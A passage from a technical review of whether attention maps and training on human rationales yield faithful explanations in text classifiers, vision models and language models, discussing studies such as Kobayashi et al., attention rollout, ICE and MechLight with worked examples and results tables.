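| Rollout, strict bound | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

Even the strict bound on the last layer did not change the DecompX score. The bound on rollout raised it by 18 points, so steering attention can change what a classifier relies on if the target constrains every layer. But the classifiers trained this way made more mistakes on all three datasets. Last-layer supervision had slightly more effect when measured with ALTI, a second method for tracing contributions. The ALTI score rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with the ordinary loss and to 68.3 with the strict bound, compared with 87.9 for the bound on rollout.

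The ordinary last-layer loss also improved F1 on unfamiliar reviews, but DecompX provided no evidence that the classifier had learned better reasons for its decisions. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad runs, as the standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. The classifiers that did rely more on the marked words generalised worse.

Ferreira and colleagues tested one pre-trained model on one task, and the marks in their training data came from a rule applied to ratings of individual phrases. Training with better marks might reduce accuracy less, but the quality of the marks would not explain why the last layer could match them so closely while the words' contributions hardly changed.

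### Accuracy as indirect evidence

Most studies of text classifiers report accuracy rather than what the classifier relies on, and steering attention often barely changes accuracy. For example, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that supervision made attention maps more plausible on three datasets while preserving classification performance. This could happen whether supervision changed what the model relies on or only its attention map.

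In a more systematic search for gains, Kamp and colleagues trained four transformers on 14 versions of six datasets, with and without an explanation loss on the last layer, using three random seeds for each setup. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version, about as many as one would expect if the loss had no effect. Only ten of those improvements were consistent across runs, and five were with BERT.

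One of BERT's gains was in argument mining, where a classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics, which helps little with new ones. The explanation loss raised BERT's F1 by 14 percent on new topics and by 1 percent on familiar ones, as we would expect if it made BERT depend less on topic words. However, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read only from left to right, did not benefit on new or familiar topics. The newer ModernBERT improved only on familiar topics, and the improvement was slight and inconsistent.

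Kamp and colleagues also tested whether training on rationales helps more when the model can already make the right prediction from the rationale alone, which is what sufficiency measures. Across six datasets, BERT tended to gain more from supervision when sufficiency was better (a correlation of −0.49 with the sufficiency score, where lower is better). With so few datasets, this could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and the correlations for the other models were weak or absent.

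For individual texts the pattern was, if anything, the reverse, with the models often more accurate on texts whose rationale was *not* sufficient. Kamp and colleagues infer that sufficiency mainly captures the effect of the surrounding context. But part of the pattern follows from how the score is calculated here, as a drop in confidence in the correct label. If the drop is 0.6, the confidence given the whole text must be at least 0.6, so the prediction is right. If it is −0.6, that confidence is at most 0.4, so with two classes the prediction is wrong. Under either explanation, sufficiency is a poor guide to which rationales to collect.

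### Rationales in pathology reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with cancer registry data in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. They trained classifiers to identify the organ where a cancer began, out of 69 possible sites, from pathology reports. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in the reports, usually a few words that made up about 4 percent of the text. Metzner and colleagues mostly used these highlights as 96,679 extra training examples, each with the report's label, so the study does not test an explanation loss. For comparison, they trained classifiers with the same number of extra ordinary labelled reports instead. The second model in the table adds an attention mechanism for words and phrases.

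| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, model with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| Reports with the rationales removed | 0.881 | 0.900 |

Adding more reports helped more than adding rationales did. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a model that never saw the highlighted passages in training was as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as one that saw complete reports. Pathology reports presumably repeat the diagnosis in other words, so the model may not need the evidence a specialist highlights, even when that evidence is correct. Performance on the rarer cancers fell slightly. For the model with phrase attention, the average F1 over all sites, which counts each site equally, dropped from 0.597 to 0.579.

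Metzner and colleagues then checked how many of the highlighted words in 2,446 test reports were among the words with the most attention. Training on both reports and rationales gave the highest overlap. Adding more reports did about as well for attention to single words, but less well for attention to phrases. Models trained without the highlighted passages had about as much overlap as models trained on complete reports, so a moderate overlap is weak evidence that a model has learned the specialists' reasons from their highlighting.

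A preliminary experiment used the marks as a mask on an added attention layer. The resulting model reached an accuracy of 0.897, compared with 0.881 for the basic model, but the phrase attention model reached 0.898 without any rationales. The extra layer may account for the whole gain.

### Supervising with the wrong regions

Human rationales could also improve a model through regularisation, because the additional training term keeps it from fitting the training data too closely. The simplest test is to train on a deliberately wrong target. The "random" rationales of Muscato and colleagues do not settle this for text, since they may have been drawn from the words that annotators had marked. Image studies provide cleaner controls.

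The best known comes from visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Such models often ignore the photograph and give the most common answer to that type of question. The dataset VQA-CPv2 breaks this shortcut by making different answers common in the training and test sets. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that had improved test accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Both methods train the model to be sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. They act on the regions' gradient importance and not on attention weights. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the relevant regions with irrelevant or random ones and averaged accuracy over five runs:

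| Target regions | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The choice of target did not affect test accuracy. Models trained with relevant targets and models trained with wrong ones were both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of questions. All versions lost accuracy on the training set. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that this loss caused the gain in test accuracy, because a model that has learned the common training answers less well is misled by them less often.

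They confirmed this with a loss that uses no image regions at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, a) + \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $P$ contains the predicted scores for all possible answers, and $a$ contains the correct scores. The second term always pushes the scores towards zero, even for the right answer. For a right answer with predicted score $p$, the two terms add up to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the loss mainly discourages confidence. With the loss applied to just 1 percent of the training set, the model reached 48.9 percent accuracy on the test set. On the older dataset VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

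The relevant targets did have some effect on the models. The region a correct answer was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant regions more often with these targets than with the wrong ones. But even with the relevant targets, this region was among the top three for only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's.

### When the right target does matter

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests give supervision little chance to work. These models receive a list of objects from a detection program, not the photograph. If the program mistakes a cow for something else, the target steers the model's attention to an object that cannot help it answer. In their data, only 30 percent of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them.

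They therefore corrected the missing and misrecognised objects in the training inputs, and tested the models on ordinary detected objects. One of their methods, AttAlign, is strictly an explanation loss because it acts on the attention weights. The table gives accuracy on all test questions with changed common answers, then on those where the program had detected everything relevant.

| Training objects | Attention target | All questions | Questions with complete information |
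|---|---|---|---|
| As detected | none | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| As detected | matched by location | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| Corrected | none | 45.4 | 62.5 |
| Corrected | matched by location | 46.3 | 64.0 |
| Corrected | matched by location and content | 46.8 | 66.2 |

The attention loss made the model slightly worse with the usual inputs but improved it with corrected inputs, by up to 3.6 points on questions with complete information. The last two rows are the most useful for separating the effect of the target from that of regularisation, since they differ only in the target. Matching by location alone marks every object near the right place, and on average more than half of the marked objects are irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant objects from the target added another 2.2 points. Reich and Schultz did not try random targets on the corrected inputs, so regularisation may explain part of the remaining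 gain.

The clearest recent case of a target that matters comes from robots. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where people looked while they controlled a robot arm, then trained the robot's own model with a KL loss between its attention and the human gaze. They compared several targets on six tasks, such as opening a rice cooker:

| Attention target | Average success (%) |
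|---|---|
| No attention loss | 59.5 |
| Equal weight on all image patches | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Gaze predicted by a separate model | 67.2 |
| Real human gaze | 73.5 |

Equal weights and a central target both made the robot worse, so regularisation alone does not explain the benefit of human gaze. Even with the right target, the loss needed a small weight. Success was 73.5 percent with a λ of 0.001, but 58.0 percent with 0.01 and 38.0 percent with 10, both below the model without the loss. Across a larger set of 18 tasks, human gaze raised success by 11 points under familiar conditions and by 10 when Pani and colleagues moved objects or added distracting ones.

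These results make it likely that the loss changed which parts of the image guided the robot, but they may not carry over to classifiers. A robot that overlooks a small button usually fails, whereas a classifier can often use other evidence in the image to predict the same label.

In image classification, making a model's attention more like people's can leave the results unchanged. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained only the attention parameters of a vision transformer to match maps of where people look in photographs. As a control, Knights trained a second model on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. The first model's attention agreed better with people's on all five measures, but some changes that look meaningful also occurred in the control. For example, people look more at living things than at objects, by a margin of 0.077 on Knights's scale. The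 margin was 0.021 in the original model, 0.029 after training with the right pairings and 0.025 with the wrong ones, so about half of the increase did not depend on pairing the maps with the right photographs.

Accuracy stayed level on ordinary photographs, on corrupted ones and on ObjectNet, a dataset of photographs unlike those in training. Knights presents this as more interpretable attention with no loss of accuracy. But accuracy could also have stayed level because the attention maps changed while the classifier kept relying on the same image regions, and the experiment did not measure which regions the predictions depended on. The change in attention was also small, which may be why it had so little effect.

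### Moving attention in a trained language model

An explanation loss changes a model's parameters, so attention and everything around it can adapt together. Changing the attention of a finished model isolates the weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports such an experiment on four language models. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head and layer:

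$$A' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the largest value, $\delta = 2$, the average attention weight on function tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent in relative terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. This did little to improve the models' use of earlier context. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points over short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA model got up to 5 points worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

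The experiment is weaker than it sounds because attention shifted so little. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by 7.4 before the softmax normalizes the weights. If function tokens hold a share $p$ of the attention, their weights should grow by a factor of $7.4/(1 + 6.4p)$. A factor of about 1.2 would mean they already held about 80 percent of the attention, unless later layers counteracted the change. The increase was also checked only for tokens five positions back, while most of the tests involved longer distances.

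Another result from the same experiments suggests why attention might matter less than the vectors it selects. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries did about a quarter as much harm to GPT-2's predictions 80 tokens later as adding random words. The model can store information about the clause in a new comma's vector, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only makes more use of the information its vector already holds. The comparison is imperfect because the random words also went into random positions.

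Reweighting can still help when it is selective. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) tests a method that changes the weight of selected image tokens in a vision-language model to reduce false statements about how objects relate to each other. Changing the same number of randomly chosen tokens, or changing values at random by the same amount, improved the benchmark score modestly, and the selective method improved it more. Only part of the method's gain can therefore be credited to attending to the right places.

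## Whether attention measures an input's contribution in transformers

People usually read an attention map to learn how much each word contributed to the prediction. The early dispute was about recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. In a transformer, a weight in one head is only a small part of a long computation, and by the last layer the vector it multiplies contains information from many words. Researchers have tried to correct attention weights for this, and recent benchmarks compare raw attention with other methods in language models.

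### Large weights on small vectors

A head does not add up the word vectors themselves. It multiplies each vector by a value matrix before the sum and multiplies the result by an output matrix afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for query $i$ as:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_jW^V + b^V)\Big)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. Matrix multiplication can be applied to each term of a sum separately, so $W^O$ can move inside:

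$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

Token $j$ therefore adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the output. The length of this vector is $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, and an attention map shows only the first factor. In this invented example, a head attends to the word "dull" and to the separator token that BERT puts at the end of a text:

| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Weight × $f(x)$ | Length |
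|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| dull | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |

The separator has nine times the weight of "dull", but "dull" contributes more than four times as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. They ran the pre-trained model on 992 passages from Wikipedia, and separators had large weights but short transformed vectors. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69. A head can therefore put its weight on a separator and add almost nothing when it has found no useful information. The short vectors may also explain why an earlier study by Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to separators had little effect on BERT's predictions.

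For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but attention weights hardly depended on frequency. Raw weights therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words such as "the". An explanation loss does not constrain vector length.

Translation can be used to check both measures independently, because people can say which source word a translated word corresponds to. In the best layer of a German-to-English system, Kobayashi and colleagues found an alignment error rate of 29.8 with attention weights and 25.0 with vector lengths. The choice of layer mattered much more, as the error averaged over all layers was 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with lengths.

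A vector's length still doesn't measure its contribution to the decision. A long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's final step, and long vectors from two tokens can cancel each other out.

### Following attention through the layers

The norm-based correction deals with one layer at a time. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) instead combines the attention weights of all layers. Ferreira and colleagues used the paper's simpler method, attention rollout, in their experiments with explanation losses.

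Rollout has to account for the residual connections. Abnar (2020), in *attention flow*, writes a layer with its residual connection as $V_{l+1} = V_l + AV_l = (A + I)V_l$, where $A$ is the table of attention weights and the identity matrix $I$ leaves every vector as it was. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens, CLS and "dull", in that order. In the first layer CLS gives "dull" a weight of 0.8, and in the second only 0.1. With invented weights for the other row, the adjusted tables and their product are:

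$$\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 0.05\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.585 & 0.415\\ 0.375 & 0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry is the share of "dull" in the final CLS vector. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, each entry sums over the paths between two positions. Here, information from "dull" can reach CLS in the first layer and stay there (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38), or move to CLS from the position of "dull" in the second (0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035). The last layer's map alone would give "dull" a weight of 0.1, about a quarter of its weight under rollout.

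Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients, and with the effect of blanking out words, better than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes them for not testing rollout on benchmarks whose relevance scores are independent of the model. Rollout also assumes that the residual connection and the attention contribute equally, and it ignores the length of the vectors and the feed-forward networks. If a head puts most of its weight on a separator that adds nothing, rollout still counts that weight in full.

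### Evidence for and against a class

Neither correction can show that a word counts against a prediction, because attention weights, products of weights and lengths are never negative. In the earlier example of "Great acting, but a dull film", a map may shade both "great" and "dull" without showing that they push the prediction in opposite directions. The map also stays the same whichever class someone wants explained.

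Gradient-weighted attention adds the missing sign. It multiplies each weight by the rate at which the score $s$ of a chosen class changes with that weight. For one head, let $g$ be the gradient of $s$ with respect to the head's output. The chain rule gives:

$$\alpha_j\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_j} = g\cdot\big(\alpha_j f(x_j)\big)$$

This takes the same vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measure, but counts only the part that points towards or away from the class. In the earlier table, if $g$ is (0, 1) for the negative class and (0, −1) for the positive class, "dull" scores 0.4 for negative and −0.4 for positive, while the separator scores zero for both. The gradient describes only small changes, so the result is an approximation when later layers are strongly nonlinear. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with relevance scores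 across all layers and removes the negative parts. The resulting map is specific to a class but shows only evidence in that class's favour.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the sign is wrong. They took the word or image region with the largest score, removed it and checked the model's confidence in its prediction. If the score was positive but confidence rose, they counted a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing an item. These are the shares of violations for raw attention and three variants:

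| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In roughly three or four cases out of ten, the most attended item tested as evidence against the prediction. But the test ignores the size of the change in confidence, so an item with no real effect would fail about half the time by chance. Some of the failures therefore probably involve irrelevant items rather than opposing ones.

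The last row suggests the same thing. A score based on the size of the gradient is never negative, so it cannot identify opposing evidence. It still reduced violations at least as much as adding the sign alone. Much of the improvement must therefore come from picking a different top item, although Liu and colleagues stress the ability to show polarity.

The text models in these experiments were LSTMs and convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on visual question answering, where gradient-weighted attention had a violation rate about 14 points higher than in the simpler models. Adding layers to the text models also made violations more frequent for almost every method, so the correction may be less reliable in a deep transformer.

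### Attention compared with random words

The most extensive recent test of attention in language models comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They keep the 20 percent of tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Normalized score retention (NSR) uses the model's score for its prediction, which is $s(x)$ on the full text, $s(x_r)$ when only the top tokens remain and $s(\emptyset)$ on an empty text. The measurement is then repeated with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50 percent is chance.

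One version of the test deletes every token the explanation doesn't highlight, and the other replaces those tokens with tokens from other texts, excluding words that indicate a label. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a positive film review. The score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. With deletion, the score is 0.72, so NSR is 0.79, and the win rate is 92 percent. With replacement, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the score drops to 0.61 and the win rate to 68 percent.

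They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English datasets, and averaged attention over all layers and heads. The table gives attention's win rates in percent, first for deletion, then for replacement. The e-SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61, 52 | 44, 38 | 64, 68 | 71, 73 |
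| LFM2 2.6B | 45, 46 | 50, 49 | 67, 66 | 57, 51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53, 53 | 71, 92 | 86, 43 | 56, 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53, 52 | 53, 75 | 85, 74 | 48, 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68, 60 | 95, 96 | 77, 78 | 62, 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 58, 56 | 84, 90 | 71, 68 | 52, 43 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62, 54 | 85, 81 | 64, 66 | 49, 47 |

Attention usually does better than chance, but often not by much. It beat more than 60 percent of the random sets in both versions in only 11 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The words it selected preserved the prediction very well for Qwen on long film reviews, but were little better than randomly chosen words for most models on AG News.

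A simple gradient score did worse than attention. Of the 56 deletion results across both methods, 14 for gradients and four for attention were below 50 percent. Nine of these 18 were between 45 and 50 percent, so they may not differ from chance, but some failures were clear. On a few film reviews, Llama 3.1's gradient scores were high for the word "a" and low for adjectives such as "gorgeous", and every random set did better. Serrano and Smith had found gradients superior to attention, but they used gradients with respect to the attention weights, and those gradients depend on the content of the vectors.

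Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with human rationales on e-SNLI, using three of the models. The win rate had almost no correlation with the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the tokens people had marked (the absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model and method). With 351 to 493 texts each, the test could have missed a weak relationship but is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

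The GPT-2 results deserve little weight. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 was right on 52 percent of SST-2 sentences, which have two classes, and on 31 percent of e-SNLI pairs, which have three. Both figures are close to chance, so there was little in its predictions to explain. Rewording the prompt also lowered attention's win rate on SST-2 from 73 to 43 percent.

BERT is closer to the classifiers that people usually train with an explanation loss. Basu and Chakraborty compared attention with three other methods on BERT, using five datasets, and attention was the best on one. On SST-2 it scored 0.40 for sufficiency, where higher is better in their version, compared with 0.62 for LIME. Attention was significantly better than random in 33 percent of IMDB reviews and in no texts from the other datasets. Those zeros are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because with 100 random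 sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and after the correction for multiple tests, no text can count as significant unless about a tenth of the texts reach that minimum.

### Attention compared with other methods

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Methods that assign higher scores keep more words and so preserve more of the prediction. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention scores kept 17. Random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.052 for attention.

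Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power. They choose the power for each method so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.41. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.1, are in the same order but have a mean of 0.5.

They compared nine methods, including random scores, on a Llama and a Mistral model with five datasets. Attention in the last layer came fourth on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for one model, and sixth and seventh for the other. At worst, it scored 0.768 on comprehensiveness, below the 0.779 for random scores. BoolQ alone caused that result, and attention beat random scores on three of the other four datasets. No method led on everything, but raw attention never ranked in the top three on average.

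These tests all lack a known correct explanation. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) constructed cases that have one by giving a language model a passage that contradicts what it has learned, such as a claim that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage, so a good explanation should rank that word near the top.

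They scored this with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the word's rank. Attention came last of four methods, scoring 0.147 with one passage and 0.162 with two conflicting passages. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between an empty input and the real one, scored 0.436 with two passages.

The winner, with 0.526, was also an attention map. Sun and colleagues call it MechLight. For every head in every layer, they compute how far its output $y$ favours the model's answer $a$ over the alternative $b$:

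$$S = (w_a - w_b)\cdot y$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the model's output weights for the two answers. They then display the attention weights of the head with the highest $S$. The ordinary attention method in their comparison picks a head from the last layer only. Attention weights can therefore point to the right word if the head was chosen for its effect on the answer. That requires a known alternative answer, but a classifier has a fixed list of classes and so always supplies one.

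### Why deletion tests can mislead

Sun and colleagues also ran the usual deletion tests on some of the same models. For Qwen 2.5 7B with one passage, attention was the worst of the four methods at finding the answer, but it had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets they report, meaning that masking its top words lowered the model's confidence the most. In many of the failures they examined, methods highlighted stop words, punctuation or openings such as "Fact:". Masking such tokens may disrupt a language model badly even if they hold no evidence for the answer.

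Basu and Chakraborty's results show how much a score can depend on the way a test alters the text. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with replacement. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on SST-2, it was 60 percent with deletion but 13 percent when they replaced each missing word with an "unknown" token. They regard that kind of masking as unsuitable for such models, but the attention map's faithfulness was the same whichever method they used.

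Replacement also has problems, because the new words can carry evidence for another class. But it damages long reviews less than deletion, which leaves only fragments. For most of the models, attention's win rate on IMDB was higher with replacement than with deletion.

Random baselines help because random deletions also damage the text. In a separate comparison on the reasoning steps of larger models, Basu and Chakraborty found that ordinary comprehensiveness and their win rate disagreed in 44 percent of 120 cases, and comprehensiveness gave the favourable verdict in nearly all of those. One Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but removing random steps usually did at least as much damage.

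In a transformer, removing a word also changes the attention among the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore propose a second version of their test that holds the attention weights at their original values. This version measures what the removed words contributed to the original computation, while the usual version also includes the effect of the changed attention.

### Training a network to read attention

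*Learning to Explain* uses human rationales to train a separate network, ExpNet, which takes the attention of an unchanged BERT as input. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from CLS to the token and from the token to CLS in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into the probability that people would mark the token.

The researchers trained the network on two tasks and applied it to a third to test whether it had learned something general. People marked the test texts, but a language model marked the training texts from SST-2 and CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The table gives token F1.

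| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, only attention from CLS | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, only attention to CLS | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Random marks | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet agreed with people better than all 12 established methods in the comparison. BERT's attention therefore contains more information about which words people consider important than a simple average shows. But the gain on CoLA is doubtful because random marks beat all 12 methods there. The 12 methods each had to highlight 15 tokens, which is probably most of a short sentence, and ExpNet's margin of error (±0.079) extends almost to the random score.

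The best result in the HateXplain column, which came from the attention that words give to CLS, is a clear case of agreement without faithfulness. In the last layer, a word's attention to CLS changes only that word's own vector, and the classifier uses only the CLS vector. Changing these weights would therefore leave the prediction exactly the same, so offensive words cannot influence the classification directly through them, contrary to what *Learning to Explain* suggests. The weights can still reflect which words are offensive, because BERT computes them from vectors that contain this information.

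## Whether agreement with people makes an explanation better

ExpNet's closest match to human marks on hate speech came from attention weights that cannot affect the prediction. A moderator might still find such a map useful, because it points to the offensive words in a long post. But someone whose post the classifier removed wants to know what the classifier actually used. Much of the disagreement about human rationales comes from researchers having different users in mind.

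### Two standards or one

Jacovi and Goldberg keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness partly because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Human annotations show what the model should have used. If a classifier calls a negative review positive because of the word "great", a faithful map highlights "great". If an annotator marked "dull" instead, an evaluator who compares the two will count the map as a failure, even though it identifies the source of the mistake. For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply training targets for faithfulness. An annotator does not know which words the model relies on.

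Their example of a judge misled by a convincing explanation closely resembles an experiment cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave 47 law students misleading explanations of an unfair model for bail decisions, and the explanations increased the students' trust in the model.

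The best reply from those who train on rationales is that machine explanations exist to help people. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney make this argument and conclude that people should judge explanations directly, though they accept that a machine's reasons may differ from human ones and still justify a decision. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a prerequisite for using it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose.

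Plausibility can help people understand an explanation, but it isn't necessary. People can understand an explanation they would never have given themselves, such as a map that highlights a website's signature.

Another reply is that training for agreement also makes explanations more faithful. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their aligned explanations as both plausible and faithful, although their loss raised the overlap with human marks far more clearly than it improved faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in language models. But in at least one experiment, training on rationales made attention match influence on the classifier's decision more closely.

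### The same training on two datasets

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained classifiers to recognise how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", the relation from "I" to "my collaborator" is positive, and the human rationale is "respect". Their model was a BiLSTM with a single attention layer. They added a KL loss with a λ of 0.3, and its target spread the attention weight evenly over the rationale words.

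To find the word that influenced a prediction most, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and took the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then asked how long someone would need to find this word by going through the sentence in order of attention. If $i$ is the most influential word and $a$ the attention weights, then:

$$\text{probes} = 1 + \sum_{j:\,a_j > a_i} 1, \qquad \text{mass} = \sum_{j:\,a_j > a_i} a_j$$

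In the earlier example, "The film was dull", "dull" has an attention weight of 0.81 and "film" has 0.11. Finding "dull" takes one probe and passes over no attention. If "film" were the most influential word, finding it would take two probes and pass over an attention mass of 0.81.

The GoodFor/BadFor dataset (GFBF) contains sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another. Its rationales average fewer than two words. The table gives the average number of probes.

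| Attention training on GFBF | To the human-marked word | To the most influential word, right predictions | To the most influential word, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.24 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.68 |

Here the loss made attention both more plausible and more faithful, and 100 rationales were enough to produce most of the effect. The map was nearly as good a guide when the prediction was wrong as when it was right, so a reader could use it to investigate mistakes. Accuracy rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent.

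The second dataset, MPQA, has longer rationales, averaging more than four words. Accuracy improved again, from 62.4 to 68.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues showed crowd workers the attention maps of the trained and untrained models for sentences that both had classified correctly. In about 700 judgments, the workers preferred trained attention 34.7 percent of the time and untrained attention 18.0 percent, with draws in 47.3 percent. Yet checking words in order of trained attention took an average of 16.98 probes to find the most influential one and passed over 0.688 of the attention mass. Zhong and colleagues report that this is worse than a random baseline and call the explanations mostly plausible but not very faithful.

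In a sentence of $n$ words, a random order takes $(n+1)/2$ probes on average, so 16.98 is worse than random if the sentences average fewer than 33 words. The mass is weaker evidence because its chance level depends on how concentrated attention is. Zhong and colleagues take 0.5 as chance, which is right when the weights are nearly equal. But suppose attention puts 0.9 on one of ten words and splits the rest almost evenly, and any of the ten is equally likely to be the most influential. The average mass is then 0.85. When attention is concentrated, 0.688 can therefore be better than chance, and so can the values near 0.8 that led them to call untrained attention on GFBF systematically wrong.

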